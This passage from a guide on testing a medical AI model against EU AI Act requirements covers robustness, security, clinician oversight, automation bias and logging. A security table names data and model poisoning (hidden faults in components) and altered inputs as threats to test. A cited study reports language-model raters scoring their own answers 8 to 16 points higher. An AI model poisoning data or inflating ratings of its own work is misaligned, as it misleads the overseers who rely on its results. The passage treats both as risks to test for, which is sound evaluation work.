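95% interval = fall ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives 8 ± 4.2 points, or 3.8 to 12.2. The limit of 5 lies inside the interval, so the verdict is "not shown", although the evidence leans towards failure. With about 400 melanomas and the same rates of loss and gain, the whole interval would lie above 5 and the verdict would be "not met". The hospital should make the software reject blurred photographs without waiting for more data, since this design measure would have priority under Article 9 anyway.

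The choice of metric can make a model look robust. Nolte and colleagues point out that robustness tests usually compare accuracy on clean and altered data, so the result depends on how the team measures accuracy. If blurring had no effect on the benign lesions, overall accuracy would fall only from 81.2% to 80.4%, even though the model missed twice as many cancers.

A feedback loop develops over time, so it needs a different approach. The Act's rule on feedback loops covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Nolte and colleagues argue that a fixed model can be affected too, because its outputs can change the patients or data it later receives, and that the general duty of accuracy may then require the provider to respond. To simulate one round of the loop, the hospital can run the model on its training photographs, relabel every melanoma the model misses as benign, retrain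 a copy on these labels, and measure the copy's sensitivity on the original test set. A fall in sensitivity would show how quickly retraining on its own mistakes could make the model worse if GPs sent only flagged lesions for biopsy.

Testing the model alone is not enough, because the Act regulates the whole system. A phone app that compresses photographs, a failed upload or an image attached to the wrong patient can cause a missed melanoma even if the model works perfectly. Nolte and colleagues read Article 15 as requiring separate assessments of the components before an assessment of the whole system. Buscemi and colleagues suggest system-level checks, including stress tests under extreme loads, a mechanism for detecting data drift, and a fallback for when the system fails. The hospital's simplest fallback is for the GP to decide without the model.

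### The case for standards specific to a context

Tamponi and colleagues use the two parts of a robustness claim to argue that general standards will not be enough, because the relevant changes depend on what the system is for, what data it uses and what kind of model it contains. They compare two studies of the same broad type of image classifier. In one, researchers tested a classifier that looked for kidney cancer in tissue slides against six methods of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to look for signs of tuberculosis in Chinese chest X-rays and tested it on American ones. Both teams compared the AUC before and after the change, but their tests otherwise had little in common.

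The Commission's standardisation request supports the argument for domain-specific standards because it calls for specifications for particular sectors and uses where relevant. However, the planned standards are mostly general and deal mainly with neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues fear that this will let providers choose their own tests and comply only superficially. They propose a general standard with shared terms and principles, supplemented by standards for each domain that list the likely changes, their causes and suitable tests. Standards bodies would also maintain a repository of good practice, to which providers could contribute new methods between official updates.

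The Commission's Joint Research Centre instead prefers a small number of general requirements, with rules for individual sectors only where strictly necessary. Separate standards could fragment the rules and become outdated faster than committees can revise them. Tamponi and colleagues reply that a shared general standard would prevent fragmentation and that the repository would keep the methods current. The second reply is less convincing because they also say that a similar OECD catalogue is out of date. Providers would also have an interest in proposing tests that their own products pass.

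Their comparison shows that two teams chose different tests, but not that each team chose all the tests its system needed. Pathology laboratories also replace their scanners, and somebody could tamper with an X-ray. If context alone decides what to test, a developer can define the context to avoid the model's weaknesses. The strongest part of the proposal is therefore the list of changes for each domain, because a team would have to explain any omission. For photographs of skin lesions, the list might include blur, poor light, hair, ink marks, unfamiliar phones and body sites that are rare in the training data. A voluntary evaluator can draw one up with GPs and dermatologists without waiting for a standard.

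### Where robustness ends and cybersecurity begins

Nolte and colleagues explain that, under Article 15, robustness concerns unintentional causes, such as faults and changed conditions, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers use "adversarial robustness" for resistance to deliberately altered inputs, which falls under cybersecurity in the Act. An ink mark near a mole is a robustness problem if a nurse drew it before surgery and a cybersecurity problem if someone drew it to deceive the model. The hospital can use the same images for both tests but should record the results under separate sub-requirements.

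The required level of resilience also differs, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is somewhat stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults than over attackers. They read both duties in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 accepts that some risk will remain. On that reading, "as resilient as possible" doesn't require the hospital to pursue every possible improvement in sensitivity on blurred photographs.

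The distinction conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cyberthreats broadly enough to include accidents, yet a certificate under that act can count as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues expect this to cause uncertainty. Recital 77, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* reproduces, gives providers another way to show compliance, through the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products. This has little value for medical devices because those rules exclude devices covered by the MDR or IVDR.

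### Testing security

Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment to separate weaknesses specific to AI from those that affect any software. A weakness is specific to AI if it would disappear when the provider replaced the AI model with fixed rules written by people. An image altered to exploit patterns the model has learned meets this criterion, but a stolen password for the photograph archive would still be a problem after the replacement. The hospital needs to address both kinds of weakness, and its IT department probably already tests for those that affect any software.

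Article 15 names several attacks that the provider's technical measures must address where appropriate. A team could test for them broadly as follows.

| Threat | What could happen | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone changes training images or labels | Alter a known number of records in a copy of the dataset and run the usual checks | Share of altered records that the checks find |
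| Model poisoning | A pre-trained component contains a hidden fault | Verify its source and digital fingerprint, then rerun a fixed set of test cases | Fingerprint matches, and results stay within the limit |
| Altered inputs | Someone changes a photograph to mislead the model | A specialist attacks an isolated copy of the model | Sensitivity on the altered images |
| Loss of confidentiality | An outsider learns whose images trained the model | A specialist tries to tell patients in the training data from others | Correct guesses, compared with 50% for chance |

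The article also lists "model flaws", a term with no settled technical meaning. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading it as flaws that let an attacker exploit the AI-specific weaknesses. In a voluntary evaluation, the sub-requirement is "not testable" until the team chooses an interpretation, which the record should state.

No test can establish that a system is secure against every attack, because attackers adapt to defences. A verdict of "met" should therefore state the attack tested, the tester's resources and the date. The risk analysis determines how much effort each threat deserves. Few people would gain from altering an image so that a GP's referral tool clears a melanoma, but many patients would be harmed if their photographs leaked. The hospital could reasonably put more effort into protecting confidentiality than into defending against altered inputs, while the maker of software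 that supports insurance claims might do the opposite.

### Language models and their raters

The calculations for the skin-lesion model rely on the model giving the same answer each time it receives the same photograph, and on a laboratory result showing whether that answer was right. Usually, neither condition holds for a language model that answers clinical questions in free text.

A model's answers can vary between runs and with the wording of the question. A team should ask each question several times, in several phrasings, and report both the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it answers correctly every time. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly and each run is independent, it has only a 59% chance of being right five times in a row. The team should not count runs of the same question as separate cases when calculating a confidence interval.

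Models tested on general benchmarks still need external tests. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) reviews large pre-trained models for diabetes, including language models. The review found no randomised evaluation of such a model in a diabetes workflow in the literature up to the end of 2025, and it warns that the training data may have included exam questions. The literature search was not systematic, so it may have missed some studies.

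Someone also has to judge whether free-text answers are correct, and because doctors are expensive, many teams use another language model as the rater. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They had five language models answer 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Ten physicians and nine language models rated the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians rated answers to the same 200 questions, and two or three rated answers to each of the others.

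The physicians did not always agree. On the 200 shared questions, the average kappa between pairs was 0.61. For a fairer comparison with the models, Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, and the average kappa was 0.709. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority view of all ten physicians, and the weakest reached 0.327. A vote among five models did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

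Good agreement on average did not rule out bias. Of the five raters that had also answered the questions, four rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than raters from other model families did. Part of this gap could be general leniency, because a rater that was generous to every model would also rate its own answers higher than other raters would. Whether it came from self-preference or leniency, the gap could change a verdict. If independent raters accepted 75% of a model's answers, a rater that added 16 points would accept 91%, enough to meet a minimum of 85%.

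The models also seldom abstained from rating an answer. Seven of the nine abstained on at most 0.5% of all answers, and two never did. The typical physician abstained on about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest. Automated ratings therefore give a team little indication of which answers need a specialist.

The study is a limited guide to clinical testing. Flashcards have short reference answers, which the physicians could see, whereas advice to a patient may be wrong in tone, timing or emphasis. In the therapy experiments by Suhas and colleagues, the model raters agreed far less with each other when they judged what was therapeutically appropriate. Philipp and colleagues also used mostly small, fast models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better.

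A team that uses a model to rate a system's answers should test that model as it would any other measuring instrument. The model should come from a different family than the system under test, and at least two physicians should independently rate a random sample of the answers without seeing the model's ratings. Before the test, the team should set how closely the model's ratings must agree with the physicians'. If agreement falls short, the sub-requirements that depend on the model's ratings are "not shown", even if the system's scores are high.

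## Human oversight: testing whether clinicians catch the system's errors

One hazard in the hospital's table is still untested: a GP follows a wrong "clear" and fails to refer a melanoma they would have referred unaided. The accuracy tests could not cover this because no GP took part. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight must be effective and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

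### Five abilities and how to test them

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the people overseeing the system must have, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the invented skin-lesion model, those people are the GPs. Two of the tests below are reader studies, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases, including some that the investigators know the model gets wrong.

| Ability | Test with GPs | Measure |
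|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Questions about when the model is unreliable, and a session with a planted fault, such as a photograph of the wrong patient | Correct answers; share of GPs who report the fault, and how long they take |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Reader study of the same lesions with and without the model's wrong outputs | Fall in the share of melanomas referred |
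| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Questions about what "benign" or a score of 0.5 means for the patient | Correct answers |
| (d) Disregard or override the output | Reader study that mixes right and wrong outputs | Override rate on wrong outputs and on right outputs |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Unannounced drill in which the model starts to clear every lesion | Share of GPs who stop it; time until they are working safely without it |

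The hospital again sets its limits first. For the questions and the drill, it can require every GP to pass, because it can retrain anyone who fails and test them again. For automation bias, it decides that the model's wrong outputs may lower the share of melanomas that GPs refer by at most 10 percentage points. The upper end of the 95% interval for this drop must be within the limit.

Stopping the skin-lesion model is simple because the GP can decide without it. With other devices, an abrupt stop could cause harm. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6, 2025) gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical system, whose software should not allow human intervention at critical moments if that would leave the patient at risk. A stop drill therefore has to check that the system stops in a safe state, as Article 14 requires.

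### Why an override button proves little

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained and told about automation bias. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system while researchers record whether they detect its errors and override it correctly. The checklist takes few resources, but a team can complete it without showing that the oversight works. The empirical test needs people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, its results may not transfer to another setting, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it.

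Langer and colleagues suggest combining the checklist with empirical testing, for example by running a test when the checklist gives unclear results. That trigger seems too weak, because a checklist can clearly confirm that an override button exists without showing whether anyone presses it at the right time. The hospital should use the checklist for buttons and training records, and test clinicians wherever an unnoticed error could harm a patient.

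Clinicians in real care let harmful advice through. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Agweyu and colleagues of a decision support system in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations reached the final clinical record.

Counting overrides is not enough either. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, an October 2026 reader study, clinicians first disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and then accepted its diagnosis in 395 of them. This 79% acceptance rate alone does not show whether they trusted the AI too much. Of the 395 accepted diagnoses, 379 were correct, while only 33 of the 104 rejections led to a correct diagnosis, so more overriding would probably have made these clinicians less accurate.

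The hospital therefore needs separate override rates for right and wrong outputs. Suppose GPs refer half of the melanomas the model has cleared. If they also refer half of the benign lesions it has cleared, their overrides are no better than chance. If they refer only a tenth of those benign lesions, they are distinguishing good advice from bad, although they still miss half of the melanomas the model cleared.

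### Ten GPs and 16 missed melanomas

In the invented reader study, ten GPs who had no part in building the model each read photographs of the 16 melanomas it missed, mixed with photographs of other lesions. They read every photograph twice, several weeks apart, once unaided and once with the model's output. Half of the GPs started with the model's output, so that practice and memory would not favour one condition.

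The GPs refer the melanomas in 112 of 160 readings (70%) when unaided and in 80 (50%) when shown the model's incorrect "benign" result. The GPs and photographs are the same in both conditions, so the 20-point fall measures automation bias.

The 160 readings are not independent, because they come from only ten GPs and 16 lesions. One very trusting GP can affect 16 readings, and one harmless-looking melanoma can affect ten. Suppose 32 readings changed from "refer" to "don't refer" and none changed the other way. The formula from the blur test, which treats the 160 pairs of readings as independent, would give an interval of 14 to 26 points. The whole interval is above the 10-point limit, so the verdict would be "not met".

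A better analysis calculates the fall for each GP and for each lesion. Suppose the standard deviation is 14 points among the GPs and 22 points among the lesions. Dividing by √10 and √16 gives standard errors (SE) of 4.4 and 5.5 points. The standard error for independent readings is 3.2 points. The three combine as follows:

SE = √(SE of GPs² + SE of lesions² − SE of readings²) = √(4.4² + 5.5² − 3.2²) ≈ 6.3 points

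The formula subtracts the last term because both of the other terms already include the random variation of single readings. With only ten GPs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 20 ± 14, or 6 to 34 points. The limit of 10 now lies inside the interval, so the verdict is "not shown". Because the interval excludes zero, the study does show that the model's errors influence the GPs, but it can't establish that the effect exceeds 10 points.

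Recruiting more GPs would help only up to a point, because there would still be only 16 lesions. An accurate model makes few errors that can be used to test its overseers, so the hospital should ask its partners for melanomas that the model missed at their sites.

The model may still do more good than harm despite this fall. In the set of 200 melanomas, the fall means about three fewer referrals on average, from 11.2 to 8 of the 16 that the model missed. If the model's correct flags raised the GPs' referral rate for the other 184 by two percentage points, the gain would be slightly larger than the loss. The hospital therefore also needs readings of flagged melanomas and of benign lesions, with and without the model.

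On the other hand, the study may underestimate the bias. At the prevalence in general practice, only about one in 1,000 cleared lesions would be a melanoma. GPs who see errors that rarely may be less alert than GPs who see 16 in one study session.

### What reader studies have found

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the design of the best-known experiment on automation bias in imaging, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the shares were 82.3% and 45.5%.

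Dermatologists in a more recent study were much harder to mislead. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified 24 skin lesions, first alone and then with advice that the researchers had made wrong for five lesions. When dermatologists were right at first and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). But when they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they corrected their answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

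This study doesn't show that GPs would resist a wrong "benign" equally well, because its participants were specialists who knew the AI was about 80% accurate and had to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. GPs may benefit more from the advice but also follow its errors more often. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which algorithmic support improved sensitivity and specificity, with the largest gains among non-dermatologists. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

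The way a study counts errors also affects its result. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tissue samples contained more than 25% tumour cells. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate is not directly comparable with the 14% of cases in which Küper's dermatologists gave up a right answer, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the errors larger.

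Several studies suggest what else to measure:

- **The action as well as the diagnosis.** In a breast-imaging simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents sometimes put an image in the right risk category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The hospital should therefore record whether the GP refers the patient, even if it also asks for a diagnosis.
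- **Behaviour instead of stated trust.** In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them.
- **How users capture the image.** *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve their biopsy recommendations. A study with stored photographs would miss this kind of problem, so the hospital should also have GPs take some of the photographs themselves.

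The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the decision. Published rates of automation bias can therefore help the hospital plan its study but can't replace it.

Long-term use of the model could also erode clinicians' skills. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, quote a European Parliament opinion warning that people who work with such systems may "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills". A single reader study can't detect this. The hospital could repeat the unaided session a year later with new lesions of similar difficulty, and include GPs who have never used the model. If the share of melanomas referred unaided fell from 70% to 60% among the model's users but not among the other GPs, skill loss would be a likely explanation.

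### Whether explanations help clinicians notice errors

One proposed remedy is to show clinicians why the model reached its output, for example with a heat map that colours the parts of the photograph that influenced it most. The Act requires that deployers can interpret the output. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not require heat maps or any other specific method.

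The most relevant experiment gives modest support for explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. They first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with the relevant regions marked and the reasons in words. Their average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same.

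Because the explanations always came second, some of the gain could come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely, since studies in radiology suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have seen. The average also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, which is a bigger limitation for testing oversight. Explanations could raise the average by persuading dermatologists to accept correct advice, without helping them to reject errors.

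Other evidence is less encouraging. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In two of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, adding explanations or better integrating the system into clinicians' work did not change their reliance on it. A heat map can also look plausible without reflecting how the model reached its output.

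The hospital can test its own heat map by adding a third condition to the reader study. If GPs refer 50% of the melanomas the system missed when they see only "benign" and 40% when they also see a heat map, the heat map may be making a wrong output more convincing. The hospital should then hesitate to use it, even if the GPs say they like it.

The hospital could also let the model withhold its output when it is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports in its full title that this increased false negatives. Those are the most dangerous errors for a melanoma tool, so the hospital would have to check referrals of melanomas separately before adopting this design.

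### Correcting a system as a case unfolds

The skin-lesion model's part in a case ends when a GP overrides it, but a system that advises throughout a hospital stay also has to respond well to correction. Chen and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with language models and AI agents on 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions from a Chinese hospital, 96 from an American one and 108 teaching cases. They replayed each case as a series of decision points (1,298 in total) and gave the systems only the information available at each point.

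Many runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision with moderate or severe potential harm. The share was 55.2% for the Chinese hospital cases, 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. The most common fault in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action. An overseer who checked only the final diagnosis would miss these problems.

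Chen and colleagues then took 150 first errors and replayed what followed with different feedback. Some runs received only an instruction to reconsider, while others received an explanation of the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

| What happened next | Told only to reconsider | Told what was wrong and why |
|---|---|---|
| The system resolved the error | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| It resolved the error and its next decision was defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
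| A new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed within two decision points | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Rejecting an error without giving a detailed correction usually failed to fix it. Detailed correction worked much better, but new problems followed it more often. The size of that difference is uncertain, with an interval of 1.9 to 19.1 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept using the correction after new test results had made it outdated.

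The ratings of harm are also open to dispute. When ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, they barely agreed on which were potentially harmful (kappa 0.16). The language model used as an automated judge rated 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the physicians.

The audit measures what happens after someone has found an error. The researchers supplied the corrections, so clinicians did not have to detect any errors. A team evaluating such a system needs a reader study to test whether clinicians detect errors, and then an audit like this one that follows the system for several decisions after each correction.

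### Who has to prevent automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act mentions the bias only in Article 14, which sets duties for providers, but it occurs when the deployer's staff use the system. Although the provider controls the interface and instructions, the deployer controls workload, working conditions and much of the training. Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Vardas, Marketou and Vardas (2025), in *Medicine, healthcare and the AI act*, add that the Act doesn't define what qualifications or training overseers need.

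The wording is also weak, because it only requires providers to enable people to "remain aware" of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat this as a duty to display a warning, which may achieve little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the measures must work, and that deployers share the duty to address the causes of bias that they control. This reading is plausible, but the text doesn't state it.

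Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, since the clinician might have made the same mistake unaided. Recreating the situation in an experiment after a patient has been harmed would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses.

Reader studies before release can fill much of this gap. They provide many decisions instead of one, allow comparison with unaided decisions and, for melanoma, can judge decisions against a laboratory diagnosis. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would require something so costly for every high-risk system. For a simple image task, the time needed is manageable. If each GP reads 80 photographs in each of two sessions, at 30 seconds per photograph, the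 study takes each GP 80 minutes.

A study can also show who is able to reduce the bias. The provider can act if referrals fall less when the hospital redesigns the screen, and the practices, as deployers, can act if referrals fall less when GPs have longer appointments. The question of who is legally responsible remains "not testable".

Any remedy has to avoid making GPs distrust the model when it is right, a risk that Laux and Ruschemeier also raise. This risk is real, since Küper's dermatologists rarely corrected their mistakes after good advice. The hospital could set its own training standard, requiring GPs to pass the comprehension questions and practise on cases with known errors before they use the model. It should then repeat the reader study with trained GPs and new lesions, and check both the 20-point fall and how often GPs override correct outputs.

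## Record-keeping: what the system must log and how to test the log

A reader study shows how GPs respond to selected photographs in a session that they know is a test. Once practices use the invented skin-lesion model on their own patients, the hospital needs a record of each use to find out what the model and the GPs did. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must capture events relevant to three purposes:

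- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, such as a run of blurred photographs or a change of model version
- helping the provider to monitor the system after release
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in use

One log can serve all three. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide *Record-keeping* suggests logging each output with its context, and using the log to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift, a gradual change in the data or in performance. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, so a medical team has to choose its own.

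A log records what happened in individual uses of the system. Technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Recital 71* page, covers the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the provider trained and tested it. For example, the documentation might report that the model found 92% of melanomas in a test, while the log would show that on 4 March it cleared a particular lesion and the GP did not refer the patient.

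Article 12 requires only that the system can record a log. Other articles require people to keep and use it. Article 19, reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months is too short for the skin-lesion model, because a melanoma that it misses in January may not be diagnosed until the spring of the following year. The hospital therefore decides to keep its entries for three years.

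Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still meets the requirements. The provider must follow a written plan, and the European Commission must publish a template for it by 2 September 2027, according to the Commission's *Article 72* page. Device manufacturers can add the Act's elements to the monitoring plan they already have under device law if the protection is equivalent. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

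Standards on logging are in development. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, had gone out for comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft gives May 2027 as the planned publication date.

### A log entry for one lesion

The hospital designs the following entry, shown here for a melanoma that the model missed.

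| Field | Invented entry | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and lesion codes | Event 48213, lesion 977 | To add later results without naming the patient |
| Time | 4 March, 10:14:05 | To put events in order |
| Model version and cut-off | Version 1.3, cut-off 0.10 | To know which model produced the output |
| Reference to the input | File number and digital fingerprint of the photograph | To find the photograph and check that nobody has changed it |
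| Output and score | "Benign", 0.06 | To measure performance and drift |
| What the GP saw | "Benign", without the score, at 10:14:07 | To know what could have influenced the GP |
| What the GP did | No referral, at 10:15:40 | To see whether the GP followed the output |
| Biopsy result | Melanoma, added 14 months later | To find out whether the output was right |

The log needs separate fields for the model's output and what the GP saw, because a connection can fail after the model produces its result. If the GP decides before the result appears, the model can't have influenced the decision, even if the two agree.

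The biopsy field is the hardest to fill because the result comes from a different computer system and most cleared lesions never get a biopsy. The field should distinguish "benign on biopsy" from "no biopsy" and "result pending", so that nobody counts untested lesions as benign.

### MedLog

A shared format would let hospitals compare their logs. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose one called MedLog, modelled on syslog, the protocol that computer networks use to record events. MedLog creates a record each time someone or something runs a model. The record has nine fields:

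1. header (time, event number and technical details)
2. model and version
3. user, which can be a person or another program
4. target, usually the patient
5. inputs, or references to them
6. internal artifacts, such as a language model's reasoning steps
7. outputs shown to patients or clinicians
8. outcomes
9. user feedback

The software opens the record when the model starts, so even a crash leaves a trace. It adds later information to the same record, such as a biopsy result that arrives months afterwards. The hospital's entry fits this format and lists both the GP's decision and the biopsy result under outcomes.

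Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places.

| Place | What the model does | Patients | Records | What the log showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Alerts stayed frequent while patients recovered |
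| San Diego | Extracts data for reports on sepsis care (a language model) | 60 | 3,766 | Repeated answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | AUC fell from 0.646 by up to 0.084 in severe weather |

The most important finding, from Bern, was that among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model's score depended partly on recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried, so a falling score could reassure staff when the data were merely out of date. Earlier testing had found only a minor effect because it left out many of the cases with missing measurements. The problem was detectable because the log recorded the age of each measurement as well as the score.

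The log was less informative about the model's effect on doctors. The chance of a new lactate test was 74% within four hours of an alarm, compared with 60% in periods without an alarm. The alarm may have prompted the test, but doctors may also have noticed on their own that the patient was getting worse. Bern stopped sending doctors first-hour alarms, but none of the pilot findings shows that logging improved patients' health.

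### Three tests of the log

The replay test checks whether the hospital can reproduce past outputs. It draws 200 log entries at random, retrieves each photograph, checks its fingerprint, and runs the recorded model version on it with the recorded cut-off. The test passes only if all 200 outputs match those in the log. A mismatch could mean that somebody updated the software without changing the version number, or that the archive compressed the photographs. Even after a pass, up to about 2% of all entries could still fail.

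Language models often give a different answer when the same input is replayed. In the San Diego pilot, repeated answers about whether a patient had an infection agreed only 86.4% of the time. The log therefore has to include the answer itself, along with the prompt and any documents the model retrieved.

The completeness test measures the share of uses that left a full record. The number of uses has to come from outside the log, because the log may be missing some. The hospital uses the server's count of uploaded photographs. It leaves the biopsy field out of the test because that field is filled in later. Suppose the server counts 1,000 uploads, of which 985 have a log entry and 940 have a complete one. Completeness is 94%, with an interval of 92% to 95%. The hospital set a minimum of 98%, so the verdict is "not met".

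The hospital should then check what the 45 partial entries are missing. If most lack the GP's decision, GPs may be closing the app before they record it. If they do this more often when they disagree with the model, the log would understate how often they override it.

The detection test checks whether the log would reveal a fall in the model's sensitivity, and after how many cases. The hospital works on a copy of the log, so the test affects no patients. It changes some outputs for melanomas from "refer" to "benign" until sensitivity falls from 92% to 80%, then checks how soon its monitoring raises an alarm.

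For the monitoring it uses a simple control chart called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The chart starts at zero and changes with every confirmed melanoma:

new total = max(0, old total + step)

Each melanoma adds 6 to the total if the model missed it and subtracts 1 if the model found it. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 24. The average change per melanoma is zero at a miss rate of one in seven, or 14%, which is about halfway between the 8% the hospital expects and the 20% it wants to detect. At an 8% miss rate (92% sensitivity), the average change is 0.08 × 6 − 0.92 × 1 = −0.44, so the total keeps returning to zero. At a 20% miss rate (80% sensitivity), it is 0.20 × 6 − 0.80 × 1 = +0.40, so the total climbs.

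| True sensitivity | Average step | Average number of melanomas until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | −0.44 | About 1,150 (false alarm) |
| 84% | +0.12 | About 81 |
| 80% | +0.40 | About 46 |

The chart meets both of the hospital's limits, which were an average of no more than 60 melanomas to detect a fall to 80% and at least 1,000 melanomas between false alarms. If practices use the model on 10,000 lesions a year and 1% are melanomas, they see 100 melanomas a year, so the chart would take about five and a half months to detect the fall. A separate chart for patients with dark skin, who account for a tenth of the melanomas in the test set, would take more than four years.

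These figures hold only if the hospital learns about every melanoma, which is unrealistic. Suppose GPs refer every lesion that the model flags but only half of the melanomas that it clears, as in the reader study, and the other melanomas stay undiagnosed for now. At 80% sensitivity, the log for 100 melanomas would contain 80 that the model found and ten that it missed. Sensitivity would appear to be 89%, the average step would be −0.22, and the chart would usually drift back to zero, so the detection test would fail its limit. The hospital can reduce this problem by linking the log to a cancer registry and by following up a random sample of cleared lesions.

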